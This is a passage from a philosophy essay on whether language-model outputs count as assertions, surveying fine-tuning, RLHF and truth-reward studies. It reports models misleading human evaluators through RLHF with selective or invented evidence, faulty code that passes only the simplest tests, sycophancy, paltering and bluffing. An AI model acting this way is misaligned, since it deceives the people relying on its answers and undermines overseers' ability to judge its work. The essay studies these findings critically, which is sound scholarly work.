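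Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this on PaLM 2-S, a Google model, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They counted a fact as unknown if the base model never produced it across many sampled answers, then varied the share of unknown facts in the tuning data. The model learned the unknown facts slowly, and they did almost no harm if training stopped early. With longer training, its accuracy on new questions fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts it had learned. The model got worse at using what it already knew. When trained to the end on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 55.8% of the questions that the base model had always got right when prompted.

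Lower accuracy doesn't by itself show that a model has learned to bluff. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) provide more direct evidence in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. When the training data gave the true answer to every question, the model made more wrong guesses as test questions became less familiar. When "I don't know" replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions, the model said "I don't know" more often instead. When the same number of "I don't know" responses were assigned to questions at random, how often the model said it no longer depended on how familiar the question was. So the base model has some signal of what it knows, and tuning determines how the model uses it.

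Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, found a similar effect when they trained Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on ordinary assistant data. They kept the requests and the numbers of answers and refusals fixed, and varied only the share of the answers' factual claims that the base model already knew. They then asked for biographies of 500 people.

| Share of known claims in training | Biographies refused | Claims supported, where the model answered |
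|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

The training data for all three models included 302 refusals, yet only the first model often refused afterwards. A plausible reason is that only its training answers were limited to information the base model already had. The drawback was that the first model also produced the fewest supported claims in total. The experiment used one base model and one dataset, and the answers with no known claims were somewhat shorter, but the result fits the earlier ones well.

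Tuning also changes how models fail. *From Loops to Oops* (2024) found that when models are uncertain, instruction-tuned versions repeat themselves less than base versions and hallucinate more. Hallucinations are easier to mistake for testimony than repeated sentences are, because a tuned model can write a made-up biography in the assistant's usual tone.

Learning to bluff does not by itself count against assertion, since people who bluff do assert. On Williamson's view, they break the rule that one must know what one asserts. The outputs of Kang and colleagues' second model fit that rule better than the first model's, but only because somebody relabelled its data. This difference does not show that the rule applies to either model.

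### A settled habit of answering

The argument that tuning makes a model begin to assert starts with BOT's dependence on its hidden prompt. BOT's voice lasted only while the prompt was in place, and a developer could replace BOT with a swindler by editing a few lines. A tuned model needs no such introduction and answers in much the same voice whoever is asking. Similarly, a geography teacher can answer a pupil's question without a script, and we treat her answers as hers partly because she is consistently ready to give them. On this view, tuning replaces a role set by the prompt with a lasting disposition to answer, and that disposition makes the outputs assertions.

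An opponent can say that this disposition is only a strong habit of imitation. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) similarly states that in instruction tuning "nothing about the model changes" except that it is more strongly conditioned to complete a question with an answer. Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, give evidence that models can learn the form of an answer without the right content. They trained models on examples that matched inputs to the wrong outputs, and these models did about as well on new tasks as models trained on correct examples.

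The three handwritten rules make it harder to argue that instruction tuning makes a model begin to assert. If the base model asserts once the rules are added, it presumably had the capacity already, because a penalty on repetition can't give a model beliefs or make it answerable for what it says. If it still doesn't assert, answering questions in a helpful tone isn't enough, and tuning must add something else. Defenders of this view could point out that small changes sometimes matter enormously, as when a signature turns a draft into a contract, but a signature does this because courts and other people treat it as binding. Tuning itself provides no such recognition, even if users do.

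Instruction tuning does add persistence and a history of selection, which a prompt alone doesn't provide. The persistence is limited, since a user can still ask the model to tell a story or play a swindler. But it makes the assistant a better candidate for having stable beliefs, and it lets users follow the assistant's record from one conversation to the next, though it doesn't make the model answerable for that record.

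In LIMA, people mostly selected demonstrations, not the model's own outputs. Zhou and colleagues took highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, and training made their model more likely to produce text like them. During such training the model doesn't write its own answers for anyone to check, much as a press can print accurate maps because somebody chose accurate originals. A small exception is that the researchers chose by hand which checkpoint to keep, using 50 held-out development prompts. This did select on the model's own outputs, but for general quality and not specifically for truth. Whether any such training history could give outputs a descriptive function depends on how function arises from selection, and training with truth rewards is a much better test of that.

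Instruction tuning turns continuations into answers in the sense that the model now answers by default. This may be enough for assertion on theories that require only a settled practice of answering questions. On the other theories, tuning is a step toward assertion because it gives hearers a consistent source to trust or distrust, even before their verdicts have any effect on the model.

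## Does training on human preferences make a model answerable to its hearers?

In preference training, people's judgments of a model's own outputs begin to change the model. If assertion requires being answerable to one's hearers, it seems it could begin at this stage. That depends on what people are judging and on whether a bad judgment is in any way bad for the model.

### From a comparison to a changed model

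In the usual form of RLHF, a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. Training generates far more responses than people can read, so the developer uses these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any response $y$ a score $r(y)$. The scores are fitted so that the probability of a rater preferring response $a$ to response $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

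A response that scores one point higher than another should therefore win about 73% of the time. Finally, the chatbot writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty discourages the chatbot from straying too far from where it started. If training found the ideal balance between score and penalty, the new probability of each response would be

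$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks when a village mill opened. The model starts with a 30% chance of giving the right date, a 30% chance of giving a wrong one and a 40% chance of saying that it isn't sure. Raters who can't check the date give either date one point more than the admission of ignorance. Raters who can check give the extra point only to the right date. With $\beta = 0.5$, the results are very different:

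| Response | Before | Raters can't check | Raters can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right date | 30% | 46% | 76% |
| Wrong date | 30% | 46% | 10% |
| "I'm not sure" | 40% | 8% | 14% |

The formula is the same in both cases. When the raters can't check, the model learns to name a date more often, but the dates it names are still right only half the time.

Preference training differs considerably from the way a class holds its teacher to account. Pupils who doubt what she says about Canberra can ask how she knows, and she can defend her claim or back down. A rater chooses between responses without giving reasons, and the model has no chance to reply. This is more like training a dog, though people also learn a good deal about careful speech from unexplained approval and disapproval.

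### Something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn give the most developed account of what else assertion requires. As Williams and Bayne describe the account, a speaker is sanctionable if hearers track its credibility, the speaker is sensitive to that tracking, and losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn think that chatbots satisfy the tracking requirement, because users can learn how reliable and consistent a chatbot is. But a company may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. A user who has learned over a year to distrust a chatbot's citations may then be applying that lesson to a different model.

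Preference training matters most for the sensitivity condition. Butlin and Viebahn point out that it shapes a model's dispositions through people's assessments of its credibility, so some chatbots might meet the condition. But they see little reason to think that losing credibility is bad for any current chatbot. They suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or care about some properties of itself or its surroundings, for this loss to be bad for it.

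They illustrate the gap with a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. People track its accuracy and their reports change what it does, but it still seems wrong to say that the thermometer asserts the temperature, or that pressing the button sanctions it. A rater's comparison resembles a press of the button, and the update to the weights resembles the recalibration. If the thermometer asserts nothing, preference training alone can't be enough for assertion.

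In preference training, the score is a number that the algorithm uses to change the model's weights. A defender of this training might count a low score as a loss to the model, but calling the score a penalty doesn't show that the model is worse off afterwards. Recalibration also adjusts a thermometer without leaving it worse off.

Williams and Bayne agree that the thermometer is a far poorer candidate than a young child, but for different reasons. The thermometer can't defend or explain its readings, switch between something like claiming and something like joking, or understand its outputs in any robust sense. If we gave it these abilities, they argue, we would be less sure that it was incapable of even proto-assertion. They therefore take Butlin and Viebahn's mixed verdict as a sign that chatbots are proto-asserters. They also note that losing credibility isn't bad for toddlers in any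 robust sense, though toddlers can still learn from being told that the dinosaur in the picture is a rhinoceros.

The toddler example is the stronger part of this reply. None of the abilities that Williams and Bayne add gives the thermometer anything to lose. If we still become more willing to say that it asserts, perhaps having something to lose isn't essential. But we may be more willing only because a thermometer that argues back makes us imagine that it minds being doubted. The toddler example avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on an imagined speaker. If her "zoo!" is even partly an assertion, a speaker can come close to asserting without a reputation to protect. But this supports only proto-assertion, and Butlin and Viebahn could accept it while denying that she has the full capacity to assert.

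Their verdict also may not apply to newer systems, since it concerns "current" chatbots and the journal *Ergo* accepted their paper in April 2024. A software agent might, for example, spend weeks negotiating with suppliers and fail if they stopped believing it. If pursuing a goal is a way of caring about one's surroundings, the suppliers' distrust would be bad for the agent. But the agent would have something to lose because of its goal, which it might have acquired without any preference training.

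### Raters and users

Even the case for sensitivity is incomplete, because the people who penalised the model usually aren't the people it now talks to. A contractor may mark down an invented court case during training. A lawyer who later receives another invented case can stop trusting the chatbot and cancel her subscription, but her distrust doesn't change the weights. The thermometer does better in this respect, because the same people read it and press its button.

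Being trained by people other than its hearers doesn't by itself prevent a model from being answerable to them. Most people learned from parents and teachers to be careful with the truth, and they're careful with strangers as a result. We still consider a woman answerable to a stranger even though her mother taught her not to make things up. However, she can also respond to the stranger. If he catches her making something up, she may be embarrassed, and she'll probably take more care the next time they meet.

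Within a conversation, a chatbot can appear to withdraw a claim under challenge. DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, reports an exchange from October 2024 in which a commercial model stated the time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user pointed out that it had no access to a clock, it apologised and said that it shouldn't have given a time. But a model trained to please would back down here too. To tell whether a model is responding to the objection or just trying to please, we can challenge it when it's right. A speaker who gives up a well-founded claim as soon as her hearer seems displeased is responding to the hearer's mood, and she may lose credibility.

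Developers can narrow the gap by training on feedback from users, so that the people who talk to one version help to shape the next. This makes the system more responsive to its actual hearers, but not necessarily more truthful. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, distinguish between feedback from hired annotators and feedback from users, and say that optimising for user feedback has already led production systems to mislead people.

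*LLM-generated text is not testimony* requires anyone who publicly asserts something to stake some reputation on it. When the lawyer cancels her subscription, the reputation at stake is mostly the company's. Many philosophers accordingly hold a chatbot's owner responsible for its words. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues instead that we can't make sense of our dealings with chatbots without holding the chatbots themselves responsible, and favours broadening the notion of responsibility over denying that their output is real speech. That may well describe how people treat chatbots, and it helps to show that hearers hold them to their word, but being treated this way doesn't give a chatbot a stake in the outcome.

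### What raters approve of

Butlin and Viebahn's point about sensitivity assumes that raters are assessing credibility. But raters report only which response they prefer, and they can prefer it for many reasons. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite earlier findings that people often approve flawed responses that are assertive, long or sycophantic. A sycophant is extremely sensitive to her hearers, but to whether they like what she says rather than whether they find it credible. So training on preferences could make a model more responsive to people without making it more answerable for the truth.

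Wen and colleagues tested whether preference training makes models more convincing without making them more correct. In one task, a version of Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers used two versions of the reward model, one trained on general human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and the other on people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests, which stood in for the way hurried people check code. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

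| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific judgements | 6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the general reward, evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers before training and 70.2% afterwards. The trained models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that were harder to read.

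The question-answering half of this result now looks doubtful. Chandna and colleagues examined the code and found that the software had cut the stories so short that about 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model received none of the story. In their rerun of the original setup, the trained model gave the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question. After they supplied the full stories, switched to Llama 3.1 and made some smaller changes, training with the general reward raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they removed the stories but kept Llama 3.1, accuracy stayed near chance.

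The critics repaired only this one setting and didn't repeat the human study. In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, they add that they'd be somewhat surprised if similar faults explained most of the programming result. Wen's team replies in the same post that such truncation is common and that they hid the story from the reward model to imitate raters with no time to check a long source.

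That reply reasonably describes some raters, but it narrows the finding. The original experiment shows what happens when neither the model nor the judge has the facts, as in the village mill example, where nobody can look up the date. The repaired experiment suggests that ordinary preferences can reward truth when the facts are available. Preference training therefore makes a model answerable for accuracy only as far as its judges can recognise it, and they are least able to do so on the questions where people most need to rely on someone else's word.

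Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, looked for a more general effect. They defined an index of a model's indifference to truth and sorted misleading output into empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading with literally true statements). Their tests included a benchmark of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 AI assistants. They report that RLHF significantly increased such output in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. The RLHF models came from the group's earlier research, which had already found that this training made models less truthful. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how large the effect is in commercial chatbots.

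On their project page, Liang and colleagues attribute the problem to timing, since raters have to guess how well advice will turn out. A shopper may give top marks to an assistant that wrongly says a camera has the feature she wants, and learn of the mistake only when the camera arrives. They propose simulating what happens next before asking for the rating, which they say drastically reduces the problem. This also brings preference training closer to ordinary accountability, since people usually withdraw their trust after they find out that a claim was false.

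### Does a bullshitter assert?

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the term "bullshit" for speech produced without concern for whether it's true, unlike lying, which requires keeping track of the truth in order to hide it. *ChatGPT is bullshit* (Hicks, Humphries and Slater, 2024) applies the idea to language models. It distinguishes "soft" bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth, from "hard" bullshit, which also involves misleading the audience about what the speaker is trying to do, and argues that the models clearly produce at least one of the two.

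Such a model's indifference to truth doesn't show that it asserts nothing. To assert something is to present it as true, and human bullshitters do that without caring whether it is true. If an estate agent who has never looked at a roof, and doesn't care about its condition, tells a buyer that it is sound, and it then leaks, the buyer will rightly complain that the agent told her it was sound. On the theories that count a liar as asserting, the agent asserts too, for the same reasons. Frankfurt, in a passage quoted by the linguistics blog Language Log, calls what the bullshitter produces "statements".

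A critic could reply that the agent is indifferent to truth only about some things. The agent cares whether his train is on time, and he knows that the buyer takes him to be vouching for the roof. A language model might be indifferent to truth in everything it produces and not understand what vouching is. That would be an important difference, but the argument would then depend on the model's lack of understanding, and calling its output "bullshit" would add nothing to it.

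Calling chatbots' output bullshit doesn't show that they assert, either. DeVilling denies that models have beliefs or intentions, yet classes a model's unsupported statement about the time of a meeting as an assertion, because users treat such outputs as claims to knowledge. He calls the result bullshit without a bullshitter. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents. If so, we'd have to establish that there is a speaker before we could accuse it of bullshitting. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, uses a thinner notion, on which a model bullshits if it answers a factual question with content it hasn't assessed for truth. A system could do that without asserting anything. Fisher adds that models with suitable guardrails needn't bullshit, and that a model's tendency to do so depends on its make-up.

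DeVilling's further claim that under RLHF "truth carries no gradient", meaning that nothing in the reward pushes a model towards truth, is too strong. As *Are language models rational?* (2024) observes, human feedback can reward truthfulness, and in Chandna and colleagues' repaired experiment the general preference reward made the model considerably more accurate. A preference-trained model needn't be indifferent to truth, but its concern for truth, if we can call it that, comes second-hand through its raters. The estate agent's concern may be second-hand too, since perhaps he checks roofs only when he expects the buyer to. But if he says a roof is sound and it leaks, he may lose his next client and will mind losing her, whereas if a chatbot gave the same assurance, its developer would lose the client.

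## Do rewards for truth give outputs the job of describing the world?

Raters in preference training can reward a wrong date for a village mill if they can't look it up. A truth reward relies on a check that doesn't depend on what raters like, such as a known answer or a source document. Butlin and Viebahn deny that a base model's outputs have a descriptive function, which is the first of their two requirements for assertion. They think a model's outputs may gain this function if it is fine-tuned for "correctness" or for "groundedness", which means keeping to what a source supports. But they think such a model would still lack sanctionability, the second requirement.

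### Hearts and heartbeats

The heart's function is to pump blood, but it also makes a thumping noise. Natural selection preserved hearts that did both, so the noise has as long a history as the pumping. But a silent heart would have kept our ancestors alive just as well. The noise is therefore a by-product, even though doctors can learn a lot from it.

We can tell a function from a by-product by imagining some hearts that only pump blood and others that only make a beating sound, then asking which ones selection would have kept. The same test works for language models. Networks don't reproduce, but each training update strengthens whatever made the favoured outputs more likely, and this shapes later outputs. Pretraining seems to favour outputs because they are probable, while a truth reward seems to favour them because they are correct. To see whether that difference is real, we need a case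 where the probable output isn't the correct one.

### A birthday nobody wrote down

The continuation a base model learns from its training text is often also the true one. The model continues "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" because its training text does, and the text does so mostly because Canberra is the capital. If Australia had put its capital in Melbourne, the model would have learned "Melbourne".

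Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, examine facts for which this link fails. If everything in the training data is true but one person's birthday doesn't appear in it, the model can do no better than spread its probability about evenly over the year. When the software draws a date from those probabilities, the date will be wrong about 364 times out of 365. The loss favours this even spread, so the errors don't mean that pretraining went wrong.

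Kalai and colleagues prove that such errors should be common. For facts that follow no pattern, a base model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because many documents mention it. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen once to estimate how much remains unseen.

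Pretraining teaches a model to produce probable text, even when that text is false. Truth looks like a by-product of this training, though it can still be regular and informative, like the sound of a heartbeat.

A defender of base models could reply that people had already selected much of the training text for truth, and that a copy keeps the original's function, as a photocopy of a map is still a map. This may be right when a base model reproduces a line from an atlas that an editor checked. But pretraining applies the same loss to novels and to pupils' wrong answers, and the model has no original to copy for the birthday missing from its training text. If a base model's new sentences have a descriptive function, it can't come from copying.

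An increase in accuracy doesn't show that training selected for truth either. In *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) trained models without giving them any correct answers. A model wrote ten solutions to each problem, and software ranked them by the model's confidence, measured by how far the probability of each token in the final answer exceeded that of the next most likely token. Training then favoured the more confident solutions. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a version of Qwen 2.5 7B went from 53.7% correct to 58.6%, and Gemma 2 2B from 85.6% to 88.1%. On an easier set, Gemma improved slightly and Qwen got slightly worse.

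Selecting for confidence can work because confident answers are more often right. But the extra correct answers are a by-product, since the same procedure would make an error more likely if the model was confident in it.

On a selection theory, then, two models could be equally accurate even though only one has outputs whose function is to be correct. That seems odd, because a user who asks both models about Canberra gets the same sentence from each. A functional theorist can answer that a model's training history determines what counts as a failure. A model rewarded for truth fails when it gives a confident false answer, while a model rewarded for confidence succeeds. This reasonably distinguishes the two functions, but it's less clear why a user should care about the distinction when deciding whether a model has told her something.

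### Customers and designers

Williams and Bayne, who cite Coelho Mollo and Millière as well as Butlin and Viebahn, suggest that being informative is arguably part of the function of some chatbot outputs. They add that many uses of chatbots depend on the outputs being informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. On this account, customers help select chatbots, in addition to training. Customers have an advantage over raters, because someone who follows bad directions eventually finds out that they were wrong.

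This kind of selection applies to whole products, and customers also keep chatbots because they write good stories or are pleasant company. But if people keep asking a chatbot factual questions because its answers are usually right, those answers have something like the history that a descriptive function requires, even if no developer rewarded the model for truth.

If a designer's intentions can supply a function, outputs can get the job of describing the world even more quickly. The first thermometer had no ancestors, but it had the job of showing the temperature because somebody built it for that purpose. A clock that stopped in the factory still has the job of telling the time. If chatbots get their functions in the same way, a company can give its model's outputs the job of describing the world by offering the model as a source of information. A truth reward would then only make the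 outputs better at a job they already had.

That would make the first requirement as easy for a chatbot to meet as for a thermometer. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that has a calculator and a database of answers, and otherwise responds "I don't know". Even that program would meet the requirement, so sanctionability would have to rule out such machines almost by itself.

### From mathematics to history

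Suppose that selection in training does matter, so that an output has a descriptive function if outputs *of its kind* were selected for being true. A developer rewards a model for correct answers to mathematics problems, and the model later tells a user when the Thirty Years' War ended. Whether this output has a descriptive function depends on which kind it belongs to. It does if the kind is "answers to questions", but not if the kind is "answers to mathematics problems".

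We should choose the description that fits the mechanism. A bird's eye evolved among seeds, insects and hawks, but it also has the job of showing the bird a parked car, because the bird sees all of them with the same mechanism. Similarly, rewarding a model for correct mathematics gives its answers about history the job of describing the world only if the reward strengthened something the model also uses for history. A habit of giving the answer that the model's own information best supports might qualify, but a habit of checking whether a calculation adds up probably wouldn't.

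Rewarding a model for working code is less likely to give its outputs the function of describing the world than rewarding it for correct mathematics. "The answer is 7" describes how things are, at least in arithmetic, whereas a program that sorts a list doesn't describe the world, and a reward for passing tests selects it for what it does. The model's comments on its program do describe something, but misleading comments don't stop the program from passing its tests.

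A reward that depends directly on facts about people bears more directly on the history question. In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze trained Qwen3-8B to disclaim knowledge of invented researchers while still answering questions about real ones. In early attempts, with an unbalanced set of questions and no limit on the reward, the model began to disclaim knowledge of real people too. Balancing the questions and aiming for typical scores instead of the highest possible ones fixed this. In one example, the trained model also corrected a user's false claim on a different kind of question, though it garbled an unrelated detail. The effect of a truth reward may therefore spread beyond its training questions, but a single example can't show how far.

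### The price of a wrong answer

A reward for truth must also include a score for "I don't know." Suppose a model's best guess about the village mill has a 30% chance of being right. If a correct answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, guessing scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so the model should guess. The same would be true if its chance of being right were 1%.

Now suppose that a wrong answer costs 3 points. The guess is worth

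$$0.3 \times 1 - 0.7 \times 3 = -1.8$$

and silence, still worth 0, is the better choice.

Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a threshold $t$, announcing it with the question, and charging $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. If the probability of being right is $p$, the average score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A penalty of 3 therefore makes it worth answering only with more than 75% confidence. (The paper's own list of examples gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

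"Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares current models to students who bluff in exams because a blank earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". When DeepSeek-V3 was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors, and told to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

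Both scoring schemes score true answers higher than false ones, so either could give outputs a descriptive function. They differ in what they train a model to do when it lacks the answer. A model trained on the first scheme may bluff constantly, but its bluffs still belong to a kind of output that was selected for being true. So bluffing isn't evidence against a descriptive function, just as it wasn't evidence against assertion.

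The second scheme also resembles the rules that philosophers have proposed for assertion. It makes stating that the mill opened in 1790 depend on how confident the model is in that claim. Williamson's rule and its rivals similarly make asserting something depend on whether the speaker knows it, believes it or has justification for it, whereas a word limit or a rule about politeness applies regardless of what a sentence claims.

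The resemblance isn't perfect. With a threshold of 75%, or even 99%, the scheme rewards a model for telling someone flatly that her lottery ticket lost, based only on the odds, which Williamson's rule forbids. A high enough penalty would discourage the claim for any particular lottery, but the scheme would permit it again for a lottery with enough tickets.

### Conforming to a rule and following it

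Gravel that falls through a sieve conforms to a rule about size without following it. A model trained with a penalty for wrong answers might likewise conform to the scoring rule only because training removed whatever produced its low-confidence answers. If the model follows the rule, its behaviour should at least change when the rule changes.

In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested this with 12 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of post-training. The models answered trivia questions under a version of Kalai and colleagues' rule, with the threshold stated in the prompt. At a 75% threshold, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain", the average rose to 91%.

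This apparent caution didn't increase with the threshold, as it should have. When the threshold rose from 50% to 90%, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the extra line in place and by 5.5 points without it. On up to 40% of the questions, depending on the version, a model declined to answer at one threshold and then answered at a stricter one. A model that followed the rule and had a fixed estimate of its chances of being right wouldn't do that, although Moon allows that the stated threshold might itself have shifted the models' estimates. The final versions of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 did no better, so verifiable rewards for mathematics hadn't taught them to follow this rule about trivia.

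To check whether the models just couldn't tell how likely they were to be right, Moon showed them their own answer, stated the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it. On a scale where ignoring the threshold scores 0 and applying it exactly scores 1, the models averaged 0.04. When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, and some versions of one model, Tulu 3, reached 0.5. Those versions could apply the rule to some extent as arithmetic, but not when deciding whether to give an answer of their own.

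Training on the rule helped only a little. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, using estimates of how likely each answer was to be right. Afterwards the model answered 31% of questions at 50%, but only 17% at an easier threshold of 30% that it hadn't seen in training. A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose. But at a threshold of 75%, where both versions had answered 5% of questions or fewer, adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt made them answer about 93%, whereas a person who had accepted the rule would still follow it when asked to be brief.

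Moon also trained models to state their confidence accurately. Two of the three trained copies of OLMo 3 learned to give "29%" as their confidence in nearly every answer. This brought their stated confidence closer to their average accuracy, but users couldn't use it to tell which answers to trust. The same method worked better on Qwen2.5-7B, in a single run.

Ordinary software can enforce the rule where training fails. In another of Moon's tests, each model judged whether its own answer was correct, and a program withheld the answer if the adjusted estimate of its correctness was below the threshold. The models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. The whole system follows the rule, but the model itself is no more careful, just as a lawyer who stops a newspaper's unsupported stories doesn't make its reporters more careful. The program also needed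 suitable data. When Moon based the adjustment on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the system could do worse than if it had never answered.

These results cover only small models and one numerical rule. People might also struggle to behave differently at thresholds of 75% and 90%, and that wouldn't show that they follow no norms when they assert. Moon reports that larger models do better. In a later study by Kalai's team, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though at 75% and 90% they still scored below a model that always abstains. A model, like a liar, can also be subject to a norm without following it well. But a theorist who thinks that rewarding a model for truth subjects it to the norm of assertion can't rely on the model's caution as evidence, because a single line about the format of the reply can produce nearly all of that caution.

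### Broersen's disconnect

In *The Knowledge-Behaviour Disconnect in LLM-based Chatbots*, Broersen (2025) argues that failures like these are built into language models. A chatbot can correctly state the rules of chess, including obscure ones that many amateurs don't know, but may still make an illegal move when it plays. According to Broersen, the model produces the rules by continuing patterns in texts about rules, and its moves by continuing patterns in records of games, so the knowledge it reports never guides what it does. He also blames this disconnect for hallucinations, in which a model keeps to the usual patterns of language even when the content strays from the facts.

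His main argument is a thought experiment about a model trained on chess books that state the rules wrongly but discuss only legal games. The model would learn to recite the false rules and play by the true ones, and nothing in token prediction would register the conflict. An ordinary model's stated rules match its play, he says, only because the people who wrote its training texts mostly played by the rules they described. More training can strengthen this correlation, but it can't make the model's knowledge cause its behaviour.

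Broersen exempts truth-telling from the disconnect. We credit a chatbot with knowledge on the basis of what it tells us, so in his view what it knows can't differ from what it says. His argument therefore doesn't show that a model's factual answers lack a descriptive function. It bears more on whether the model treats anything it says as a reason to act. If a chess teacher explains how bishops move and then moves one sideways, she has either made a slip or not understood her own explanation, and we'd expect her to be embarrassed when a pupil points it out.

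The thought experiment shows that token prediction *can* produce a model whose statements and behaviour are unconnected, but not that it does so whenever the training texts are consistent. A network might predict such texts more efficiently by using the same information to state the rules and to choose moves. Broersen says that if a knowledge-based system's knowledge had been different, its behaviour would most likely have been different too. We could test for this by telling a chatbot that bishops move like rooks in today's game and seeing how it plays.

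*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured how confident GPT-4o was in its answers to multiple-choice questions, then gave it the option of abstaining. Low confidence predicted abstention even though nobody had given the model a threshold for abstaining, and the effect was about ten times as large as that of alternatives such as question difficulty. So the information behind an answer seems to affect whether this model gives it. Broersen could reply that a probability inside the network isn't knowledge that the chatbot reports. That would preserve his claim about declarative knowledge, but the disconnect he uses to explain hallucinations would be smaller.

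Moon's results suggest a more limited disconnect. Two of the larger open models in the study, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, applied the threshold fairly well when told the probability that an answer was right. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstentions by only about three percentage points.

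## Does assertion need a stable first-person persona?

If a teacher tells her class on Monday that Canberra is the capital of Australia, a pupil can ask her about it on Tuesday. She can defend or withdraw the claim because it is still hers. Rewarding a chatbot for accuracy can make its sentence about Canberra more reliable, but it doesn't create a speaker who still owns the claim the next day and can defend or withdraw it.

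One argument that assertion needs a stable persona is that a commitment has to belong to someone, and nobody can hold a speaker to her word if she disappears as soon as she has given it. None of a base model's voices lasts beyond its prompt. If the argument is right, a model begins to assert when training gives it one first-person voice that it keeps from one conversation to the next.

### Who could answer tomorrow?

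Suppose a chatbot tells a user that the village mill opened in 1790, and she wants to challenge the claim the next day. She might be challenging the model's weights, the hardware that ran them, the conversation, or the character the chatbot presents.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), the philosopher David Chalmers assesses these candidates by looking for a single system that actually processes the user's messages and produces the replies. It should also last through the conversation and have coherent beliefs and desires, or something like them, that match the ones it appears to have. The weights don't qualify, because they define an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different contexts. The hardware does the processing, but it doesn't qualify either, because a provider may handle one message in New York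 and the next in Texas, on machines that are also serving many other users.

A better candidate is the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens. But some services switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of instances that each inherit the conversation so far from the previous one. In the abstract for the Simons Foundation's *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* seminar, he describes the things we talk to as "virtual entities bound to conversation-based memory threads". He compares them to the employees in the television series *Severance*, who have separate memories at work and at home. An employee who tells a colleague at work where a file is can't answer questions about it at home that evening, but she can when she is back at work the next morning.

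Chalmers uses quasi-beliefs to identify the speaker without first settling whether it has a mind. Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*, explain that a system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really believes anything. If a thread's replies give 1790 whenever the mill comes up, and build a history of the village around that date, the thread quasi-believes that the mill opened in 1790. Chalmers admits that quasi-beliefs are easy to have, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of a flat has them. They help us tell one speaker from another, but a theory on which assertion expresses belief needs more than quasi-beliefs.

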